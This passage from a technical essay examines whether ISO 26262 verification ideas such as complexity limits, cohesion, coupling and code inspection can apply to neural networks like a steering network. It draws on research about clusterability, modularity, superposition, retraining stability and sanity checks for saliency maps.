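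*Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on the entropy of the network's nonlinear behaviour, meaning how unpredictably its ReLUs switch on and off. A ReLU that is on for every input adds nothing to the measure, because it acts as a plain weighted sum. The measure does not require counting regions, and it works for ReLU networks of any layout, including deep convolutional ones. In small networks trained on MNIST, it behaved much like the region count, levelling off during training at values that depended little on the width of the layers. Its value depends on the images used to calculate it, so a steering network could score much lower on motorway footage than on town footage. A carmaker would need evidence that driving networks above some value are harder to test or fail more often before it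 could use any of these measures as it uses the limit of 10.

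## Are the parts inside a trained network cohesive and loosely coupled?

An engineer can judge the cohesion and coupling of a handwritten program by reading it, because function names and parameter lists show what belongs together. A trained network has neither, so researchers have to test for both properties experimentally. To test cohesion, they check whether a group of neurons or weights serves one function. If the group is cohesive, removing it should damage that function and little else, and ideally the group should still perform the function when the rest of the network is removed. To test coupling, they measure how much changing one group alters what the others do.

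Nearly all the experiments so far use image classifiers, language models or toy networks, so their results apply to a driving network only by analogy.

### Dividing a network by its weights

The weights alone give a first estimate of coupling. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, drew each network as a graph in which every neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. In convolutional networks, each filter's output counted as one node. An algorithm then divided the nodes into 12 groups, trying to keep strong links inside the groups, and the researchers scored the result with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

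n-cut = W₁/vol₁ + W₂/vol₂ + … + W₁₂/vol₁₂.

Here Wᵢ is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and volᵢ, the group's volume, is the sum of the link strengths of all its neurons. A link inside the group counts twice in volᵢ, once for each end. Suppose a network has two groups, with links of total strength 8 inside each group and 2 between them. Each group has a volume of 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, so the n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.11, which is the average share of a group's volume that comes from links leaving it.

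An evenly connected network divided at random into 12 equal groups would have an average share of about 11/12, or 92%, and an n-cut of 11. But any uneven set of weights can be divided somewhat better than that by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, repeated the division, and checked whether the trained network scored lower than its shuffled copies. In the table, dropout means switching off random neurons during training, and pruning means deleting the weakest weights, here 90% of them. The last column is the n-cut divided by 12.

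| Network | N-cut | Average of shuffled copies | Share leaving the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 89% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
| Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

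The fully connected networks show a small but reliable effect. All five that the team trained without dropout or pruning scored better than every one of their 50 shuffled copies. But 84% of the link strength still leaves the group, which is too much to count as loose coupling in software engineering. The small convolutional networks, which are the most similar to PilotNet in the table, showed an effect on digits only when the team added a penalty on large weights, and pruning then removed it. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffled copies score almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture, so most of the separation comes from the network's design and very little from training.

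The clusterability that training adds seems to come from the network learning its data. Fully connected networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels failed to learn them, and their n-cut stayed where it had been before training. With only 3,000 such images, the networks trained without dropout memorised them all and became more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The task also matters. Networks trained to add two digits shown side by side separated more clearly from their shuffled copies when the digits could differ than when they were always the same. When the digits can differ, it helps a network to process the two halves of the image separately.

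A low n-cut can't establish cohesion, because the calculation doesn't account for what the groups do. A group of tightly linked neurons might serve several functions. The values also depend on the definition used. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) includes an extra factor of one half, which would reduce 8.35 to about 4.2 for the same network.

### Finding a group by what it does

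Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function first and then looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and gave each weight an on/off switch. They then trained only the switches, together called a mask, on one part of the task, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights still on after this training are the ones the network needs for that part.

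The researchers looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped near the input and output and much less in the hidden layers, so the networks specialised to some extent. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

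Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for one operation and asked the network for the other. A feedforward network tended to correctly perform the operation whose weights were kept, while a recurrent network, which processes its input in several steps, tended to produce invalid answers. They take this as a sign that the recurrent network had intertwined the two operations more. Two networks can therefore both have a group of weights for addition but differ in how tightly that group is coupled to the rest of the network.

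To test for reuse, the researchers trained networks on two additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, whereas a programmer would write one and call it twice. When the researchers removed the weights for the first pair, a feedforward network's accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. A recurrent network's accuracy after the same removal was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers made the input and output weights of the two pairs identical by hand, and the masks for the two pairs then overlapped almost completely.

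Two independent adders are cohesive and loosely coupled in a narrow sense, but testers who have checked one have learned nothing about the other. Copied and pasted code has the same problem, but in a network no one knows how many copies exist. PilotNet's convolutional layers avoid part of this problem because each filter slides across the whole image, but nothing makes its fully connected layers use the same weights for left and right bends. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network's weights have to carry data to the right place and transform it at the same time.

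They also tested image classifiers on ten classes of object. For each class, they found weights that only that class needed, even in the layers that detect features. Removing those weights sharply lowered accuracy for that class but barely affected the others. Without the airplane weights, networks classified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The classes therefore have some weights of their own and share others, and changing the shared weights for airplanes could also affect ships.

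### Large language models

These early studies used small networks. Work from 2026 has found specialisation in much larger networks, and some of the reuse that Csordás and colleagues did not find.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much every neuron contributed and kept the top 0.1%. The average overlap in these neurons was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

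They then replaced the values of one task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have had for a different version of the problem, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy dropped by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks outside it. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4% inside the domain and under 0.5% outside. Physical reasoning neurons were less selective, with drops of 16.0% and 4.1%.

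Arithmetic problems in different formats drew on the same neurons, which is a kind of reuse. This may not contradict the double-addition result, because Csordás and colleagues found that sharing followed shared inputs and outputs more than similarity of function, and in a language model every problem and answer is text.

However, a domain is a very coarse component. An engineer could not allocate a safety requirement to "physical reasoning", and with an overlap of 12.9%, tasks within a domain still differ considerably. An average drop of 2.5% elsewhere would also be weak evidence that one component can't interfere with another.

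*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller groups. The researchers ran ten million text prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. Neurons that repeatedly appeared together became candidate groups. The researchers then used new prompts to test whether each group met both requirements for cohesion. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing the other neurons of the same kind in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

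One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue with a vowel after the word "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Keeping the six and removing nearly all the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers changed it by only 0.08. This is strong evidence that the group is cohesive, and its boundaries do not follow the layers that people designed.

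Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, but removing several does, so a tester who switched neurons off one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them was important. The group is also not fully independent of the rest of the network, because it works only while certain "always on" neurons are running. Shilov and colleagues had to leave four of these on in this test. The model has 17 in total, and they rank among the most influential neurons for more than a fifth of all prompts.

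The groups also explain only a minority of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group passed all the tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 3.3% if the group has to account for at least twelve layers. Some of the rest may be unexplained because of limits in the search, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge, but some may be computation that doesn't divide into small groups of neurons.

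Two other papers suggest that the parts are coupled. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into modules with recognisable subjects such as programming, and often finds that one module, such as linguistics and translation, is a hub connecting the others. A fault in such a hub could spread widely. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained without noise learned non-modular solutions even to tasks that divide naturally into parts. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Two tasks can rely on different neurons even if strong weights connect those neurons.

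### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a curve. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect deliberately in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a smaller number of hidden values h and then recover the list:

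h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Each column can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction that its feature pushes the hidden values.

Suppose a network has to record whether an image contains a pedestrian, a cyclist and a traffic cone, using 1 for present and 0 for absent, and it has only two hidden values. It can draw three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

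- pedestrian: (1, 0)
- cyclist: (−½, √3/2)
- cone: (−½, −√3/2)

If p, c and t stand for the pedestrian, the cyclist and the cone, the first hidden value is p − ½c − ½t. It has no single meaning, since all three objects change it. To recover the pedestrian, the network multiplies the hidden values by the pedestrian's arrow. Any two arrows at 120 degrees have a product of −½, so every object subtracts half a unit from the reading for each of the other two. With the biases at zero, the results are:

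| Objects present | Readings before the ReLU (p, c, t) | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one object is present, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. If two are present, each is recovered at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty road.

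The triangle may still give the lowest training error. If each object appears in 5% of images, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of images, and the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three readings, is about 0.004. An alternative is to give the pedestrian and the cyclist a hidden value each and always guess the cone's average, 0.05. This has an error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about twelve times as large. If each object appeared in half of all images, the triangle would be worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for the alternative.

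Elhage and colleagues saw this switch in networks they trained. With five features and two hidden values, a network represented only the two most important features when all features were common. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They also defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets, which for the triangle is

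1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.

Superposition undermines both cohesion and loose coupling. A neuron that carries three features is not cohesive, and adjusting the cyclist's arrow changes the pedestrian's reading whenever a cyclist is present. Superposition also undermines testing one function at a time. In the example, a tester who showed the network a pedestrian, a cyclist and a cone in separate images would record three perfect scores and miss the interference. The toy networks tended to put features that often appear together in separate directions and features that never appear together in opposite directions. If a driving network does the same, its worst interference will be between features that rarely appeared together in the training data, and developers will also have the fewest test images of those combinations.

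How much of this happens in real networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. They noted that some neurons in image classifiers match single features, but that this seems rare in language models. A follow-up with larger toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), confirmed that networks tend to represent frequent features better than rare ones, and found that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changes how much superposition occurs. The small groups that Shilov and colleagues found suggest that some functions in a language model use neurons that do little else, but only on a minority of prompts.

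### A shared channel that resembles a global variable

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, adds another source of coupling. Each layer in PilotNet receives only the output of the layer before it, whereas every block in a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that list. A later block can therefore use the output of any earlier block.

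Programmers call this arrangement a global variable, a value that any part of a program can read or change. They avoid global variables because the number of possible dependencies grows quickly. Nine layers in a chain have eight connections, but nine blocks on a shared stream have 36 pairs of writer and reader. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with two blocks each, so it has 2,016 pairs.

Global variables are easier to trace than the numbers in the residual stream. A global variable has a name and a meaning, and a text search will find every line of code that uses it, whereas the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a representation like this, someone could mix all the numbers together with a reversible formula and build the reverse formula into the weights that read them, without changing the model's behavior. An analyst therefore has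 to look for meaningful directions in the stream, and through superposition the stream can hold more of these directions than it has numbers.

In other respects, the residual stream is easier to manage. Blocks run in a fixed order, so an analyst knows that block 20 can't influence block 10 in the same pass. A block can only add to the stream, although it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding the opposite. In a network that processes each image separately, the stream starts afresh each time, so it holds no stale values from the previous frame. If one block writes in a direction that another doesn't read, the two are not coupled in practice, which might be why the language neurons of Han and colleagues can fail with so little effect on other domains.

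### Changing anything changes everything

Since 2014, developers of machine learning systems have described coupling with the slogan "changing anything changes everything", or CACE. If the data for one input changes, retraining may change the weight given to every other input. Adding or removing an input, or altering the training settings, may have the same effect.

Changing one input to a model can change the best weights for its other inputs. Suppose a car measures its position in the lane once from the left line and once from the right, and a trained model takes a weighted average of the two measurements. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so if a new left camera doubles the error on that side, they become 0.2 for the left and 0.8 for the right,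 even though the right camera has not changed.

In the imaginary lane-keeping program, the evidence for the limiter remained valid with a new camera. CACE implies that a neural network has no boundary that would protect evidence about one part from changes elsewhere. The slogan exaggerates, since retraining may change some weights only slightly. It also concerns retraining, whereas Han and colleagues disturbed a few neurons in a finished network and found the damage mostly contained. Retraining can adjust every weight at once, so a network could pass their test and still change throughout at the next update.

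### What stays the same after retraining

Salay and colleagues claimed in 2017 that retraining can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, a stronger claim than CACE. Testing it requires training the same kind of network several times and comparing the results. Much of the published work on stability instead keeps one network and repeats only the analysis with a different seed, the number that determines the random choices.

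Some methods of analysis are very repeatable. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same function in the same network, the masks overlapped by 93% on average. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method of finding circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. In 40 repeats for each of 100 image classes, the circuits overlapped by 97% on average. The paper also cites evidence that another popular method gives substantially different circuits on different runs.

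Sparse autoencoders are less consistent across training runs. Developers train these secondary networks to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, partly to undo superposition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared lists from different random seeds and matched 91.8% of the features in a list of 512 but only 54.5% in a list of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% for a list of 15 features, against roughly 30% in earlier work on large lists. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader groups of related features may be more stable.

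A convincing description of a feature does not show that the feature will recur when the network is retrained. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that automatic descriptions can score well even on features from a network with random weights, and those features did not recur across seeds. So when two retrained networks appear to have different parts, some of the difference may come from the method used to find them.

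There is less evidence on networks themselves, and it is mixed. In favour of stability, Elhage and colleagues note that curve detectors appear reliably in sufficiently capable vision networks. Shilov and colleagues cite work that found the same families of neurons in independently trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlap between tasks across the six models they studied, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means an identical ordering. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned networks on digits and divided each into seven groups. The n-cuts averaged 4.56 and varied by only about 0.05, so the degree of separation was repeatable, though the groups themselves may not have been.

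However, *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, reports work that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. The paper also cites a finding about components that help a language model work out which sense of a word is meant. The most important of these components appear in different layers when the model is trained from a different seed.

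The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how a larger change could happen. In the network with five features and two hidden values, Elhage and colleagues gradually made one feature rarer. The pentagon stretched at first, but when the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two opposite pairs, which left the fifth feature unrepresented. Near that threshold, a slightly different training set could determine whether the network represents the feature at all. Training also got stuck in inferior arrangements, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best. This supports what Salay and colleagues said about local optima, at least in a very small network.

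Retraining probably doesn't change a network's parts arbitrarily, since common features and the broad division of labour tend to return. However, the neurons responsible, their location and the treatment of rare features can change. A safety assessment could therefore describe a function and a procedure for finding the neurons that perform it, instead of specifying particular neurons. Developers could repeat the search and the tests on each new version, reusing the test design but not the earlier results. This approach would work least well for rare objects on the road, which often matter most for safety.

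## Can people inspect a trained network as they inspect a software design?

Part 6 expects people to read software as well as run it. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through a design or a piece of code, and they look for mistakes along the way. An inspection has the same aim but follows a planned procedure, usually with a checklist. Part 6 gives the two methods the same levels for architectures and for units, according to the tables that Ansys reproduces:

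| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |

ISO therefore favours the informal method at the lowest risk level and the formal one at the others. Both are lettered entries in the table, so a developer may use other methods if they justify the choice. For example, NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps one of the company's development processes onto the standard, leaves out pair programming although ISO recommends it at every level. The stated reason is that the company's engineers work in many places and at different speeds. A developer who wanted to drop inspection at ASIL D would need a much better reason.

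### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs something readable, something to compare it with, and enough knowledge to recognise a fault. The steering limiter from the imaginary lane-keeping program is easy to review. Its requirement might be that the steering angle never changes by more than a set amount per second. If the programmer typed "less than" where the code needed "greater than", a reviewer comparing the code with the requirement would probably notice without running the code.

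NVIDIA's process requires at least two people to review every change to units written in the programming language Ada or in SPARK, a subset of Ada that a tool can check by mathematical proof. If the tool can't prove a unit correct, inspectors compare its design with the requirements and its code with the design. The code must also be comprehensible in context and stay within the limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity. Proven code is exempt from that limit, but people still check by hand that its requirements are complete and correctly expressed.

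Reviewers cannot read PilotNet's weights as they would read a software design. At 500 numbers to a page, the weights would fill about 500 pages, and none of the numbers has a stated purpose. In a walk-through, the engineer who trained the network could explain the layers and the training program, but not why a particular weight is 0.03, because the training algorithm set it.

The network also lacks a complete specification, although this may matter less for a human reviewer. Salay and Czarnecki note that someone doing a walk-through of a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, since everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians. The same is roughly true of steering, since any experienced driver would object to a rule that steers towards shadows, provided they could see the rule.

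Updates make the problem worse. Ansys sells a tool that finds which parts of a graphical software design have changed, so that reviewers need to read only those. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a list of the changed weights could be about as long as the network itself.

### How many of the standard's methods survive

Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of unit-level techniques don't apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes doesn't apply because a network has no variable names. Of the remaining techniques, some work unchanged and others need adapting. Boundary-value analysis works unchanged because the tester needs only the inputs and outputs. Fault injection does too, since a tester can break links or change weights at random. A walk-through needs adapting because people can't read the network.

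The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged were mostly relevant to the lower ASILs, where developers need them least. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO define such techniques by their intent. For example, the naming rule exists to make code clearer, so ISO could ask for any accepted way of increasing clarity. For inspection, this would mean asking for evidence that people understood the component well enough to find faults in it, whatever method they used.

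The figures of 26% for verification and 97% for testing, mentioned earlier, come from a score that Salay and Czarnecki calculated for each ASIL:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a).

Here a is the ASIL, and the sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R is 2 for a highly recommended method, 1 for a recommended one and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the method still works under the stated condition and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are then averaged over the four ASILs.

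| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between ASILs, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. Testers need a specification to judge whether a result is right. Verification depends more on whether people can understand the component.

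An end-to-end steering network has only a partial specification and can't be interpreted. Neither row describes that combination, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for it. But a method that fails when either the specification or interpretability is missing will presumably also fail when both are, so with no specification the scores could be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A good partial specification would raise the testing limit.

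The 0.26 also depends on a judgement about methods other than reading. The 2018 edition's list of unit verification methods has eight rows that closely match the ones Salay and Czarnecki assessed at unit level. With R as the weight, they are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-formal verification | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
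| Formal verification | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Control flow analysis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data flow analysis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Static code analysis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis by abstract interpretation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Share left without the first two | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If a network ruled out only walk-through and inspection, the average score would be 0.75. The published figure also covers architectural methods and uses the older edition, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that Salay and Czarnecki must have excluded most of the other methods too. Their reason is that people need to understand an implementation to interpret an analysis tool's output. Yet later in the same work they describe possible substitutes for several of these methods, such as solvers that check properties of a network. Accepting these substitutes would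 raise the score.

The score also treats each method as either usable or useless, and it counts recommendations rather than faults found. A score of 0.97 for testing means that nearly all the standard's testing methods can be carried out, not that they would find 97% of the faults.

### What people can inspect today

Much of what determines a network's behaviour is text that engineers wrote and can inspect in the usual way. Salay and Czarnecki propose requirements for most of it, including the data, the choice of model and the training procedure. The examples in this table apply these requirements to a steering network like PilotNet.

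| Work product | Reviewers compare it with | A fault they could find |
|---|---|---|
| Data specification | The conditions in which the car will drive | No wet roads at night |
| Data preparation code | The data specification | Steering corrections with the wrong sign for frames from the left camera |
| Loss function, which measures error during training | The safety requirements | The same penalty for drifting into oncoming traffic as for drifting onto the shoulder |
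| Layer design | The partial specification | Layers that react differently when the same object appears elsewhere in the image |
| Training settings | The planned procedure | No measure against memorising the training images |
| Comparison of training and operation | The design of the production car | A camera mounted at a different angle |

These inspections are worth doing. The sign error would train the network to steer further off course whenever the car had drifted. An inspector might find the error in minutes, while testers would see only a car that sometimes fails to recover.

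Inspecting these documents still isn't the same as inspecting the learned function. Under a footnote in the ISO 26262 tables that Ansys reproduces, developers who draw software as graphical models can inspect the models instead of the code, if evidence justifies confidence in the program that converts them to code. A developer could cite this precedent to argue that the data and the training program are the "model" and that training is the conversion.

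The argument fails because a qualified code generator produces code that behaves as the drawing specifies, while a training algorithm only fits the weights to a finite set of examples. Salay and Czarnecki warn that it may pick up details peculiar to that set. For example, if every left bend in the training footage happened to have a reflective post beside it, the network might learn to steer by the posts, even if the footage satisfied a sensible data specification and the code had no faults.

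Part 6 requires unit verification to give confidence that a unit has no unintended functionality. Steering by posts is an example of such functionality. For code that its tool can't prove, NVIDIA relies on inspecting the implementation and measuring code coverage. The developer of a neural network can't rely on either method, because the implementation can't be inspected in the same way and coverage is almost uninformative.

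### Explanations as a substitute for reading

If people can't read a network's weights, software might translate the weights' effects into something they can read. Salay and Czarnecki divide explanations into global ones, which describe the whole model, and local ones, which describe a single prediction. They also distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how the model reached its output, from justifications, which describe how a person might defend that output. For example, a second network trained on human commentary could produce the sentence "turning left because the road bends left" when the driving network was steering by a post. Only introspective explanations can support a safety argument, however convincing the justifications are.

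Salay and Czarnecki want developers to use explanations to show that every feature the model uses has a causal relation to the correct output, and to check that the model passed or failed each test for the right reason. For example, a network that passes a test on a left bend because of the post has passed for the wrong reason.

The most common local explanation for images is a saliency map, a picture of the input in which the brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Several popular methods build on it:

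- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness.
- Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the gradients along the way, then multiplies the total by the difference between the image and the blank.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.
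- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

In a ReLU network, the gradient is exactly the list of coefficients in the linear formula for the current activation region. For PilotNet, this would be 39,600 numbers that are correct for one camera frame and nearly identical ones. They give no information about the next region, which has a different formula. An inspector can learn what a limiter does for every input by reading it, but a saliency map covers only one frame.

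PilotNet's last convolutional layer produces a grid one cell high and 18 cells wide, so a GradCAM map from that layer would have 18 vertical strips. It could not distinguish a lane marking from a tree directly above it in the image.

### Testing the maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In their model randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. If a map stays the same after all the trained weights have been replaced, it can't help anyone debug the network.

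The data randomisation test compares the saliency maps of a properly trained network with those of a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network can only memorise the labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

| Method | With random weights | With shuffled training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
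| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object's shape remains visible, signs change | Object's shape remains visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also produced almost the same maps when the weights were random. For one photograph of a bird, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after randomising several blocks of the network.

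The maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. This matters for driving because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all strong edges. An edge detector would highlight lane markings too, so a saliency map that highlights them may give a reviewer false reassurance about a steering network.

A small example shows why the shape remains visible in gradient × input. An image has six pixels, four white ones in the middle and a black one at each end, and a model computes only a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient is then the list of weights.

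| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Random weights | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Map from trained weights | 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |

Both maps are blank at the ends and strong in the middle, because multiplying by a black pixel always gives zero. If the software draws only the size of each value, as it often does, both maps look like the same white bar. The rank correlation between them, which compares the order of their values, is 0.53 when the signs are ignored and exactly 0 when they are kept. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that in real networks the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the maps still looked alike to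 a person.

The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that methods such as guided backpropagation had scored very well on earlier metrics even though their explanations do not depend on the network's weights. A developer who chose an explanation tool by those scores could have chosen one of the worst for inspecting a network.

### What passing the tests proves

Later work mostly confirmed the results and produced better methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that another popular technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, also kept showing a bird after several blocks of a network had lost their trained weights, and proposed a modified version that removed most of the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests on eight methods and found that all those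 that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are random. The tests are still used on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a transformer that classifies images, and the transformer's maps changed greatly.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in an image, which are closer to what a car needs than classifiers are. It rightly describes the tests as checking very basic assumptions, since passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. For example, a program that used the weights to generate a random pattern of dots would pass the weight test perfectly, because new weights would produce new dots.

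Even real saliency methods may pass a sanity check partly because of noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Some of the change in a map would then come from this noise, and would not show that the original map accurately described what the network had learned.

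### Could a reviewer find a planted fault?

The most relevant test of an inspection method is whether people find faults when they use it. The randomisation tests come close to this, because a network with random weights or shuffled labels is about as faulty as a network can be. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst could plausibly mistake the shuffled-label network's integrated gradients and gradient × input maps for legitimate ones. They judged this by looking at the maps themselves and did not measure how often reviewers were fooled.

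It is still a poor result for those methods, since a few hundred test images would show that the network is guessing, without any need for a saliency map. Inspection is most valuable for faults that ordinary tests miss, such as a network's reliance on posts when it has only been tested on roads that have them.

A saliency map might reveal the posts, but only if a reviewer saw a frame with a post in it, noticed the highlight and considered it suspicious. A method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight the post in a healthy network too, so the reviewer would either raise a false alarm or learn to ignore highlighted posts.

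Other faults would barely show in the map. Salay and Czarnecki give the average pixel value as an example of a feature that a pedestrian detector shouldn't use, however well it correlates with pedestrians in the data. Suppose a steering network relied equally on the average brightness of the frame and on a lane marking that covers 100 pixels. The influence of the average would be spread evenly over all 13,200 pixels, so each pixel of the marking would have a gradient roughly 130 times as strong as a pixel elsewhere. The map would show a bright marking on a dark background, and a reviewer would approve it.

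Attribution graphs, which researchers use mainly on language models, are closer to a design document than heat maps are. Each graph covers one input. Its nodes are features inside the network, and its arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. For a driving network, a reviewer could follow the chain from "post on the right" to "bend to the left" to the steering command, and object to the first step.

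The node labels are a weak point because people or other models write them after training. The work on unstable features described in the previous section found that automatic descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights, the same problem that saliency maps have. Coverage is also a problem. Shilov and colleagues found neuron groups, a related kind of explanation, that covered only about a tenth of new prompts, and an inspector who could read only a tenth of a program would not approve it. Like a saliency map, the graph also covers only one input at a time.

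Developers could test how well any of these aids works before relying on it. Part 6 already includes fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting software to see how it responds, and developers could adapt it to test reviewers. They could train pairs of steering networks, identical except that one of each pair learned from footage with posts at the left bends, and choose test frames on which both steer correctly. Reviewers would see the explanations for both networks and pick the faulty one, without being told what kind of fault to look for. A reviewer who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 pairs right.

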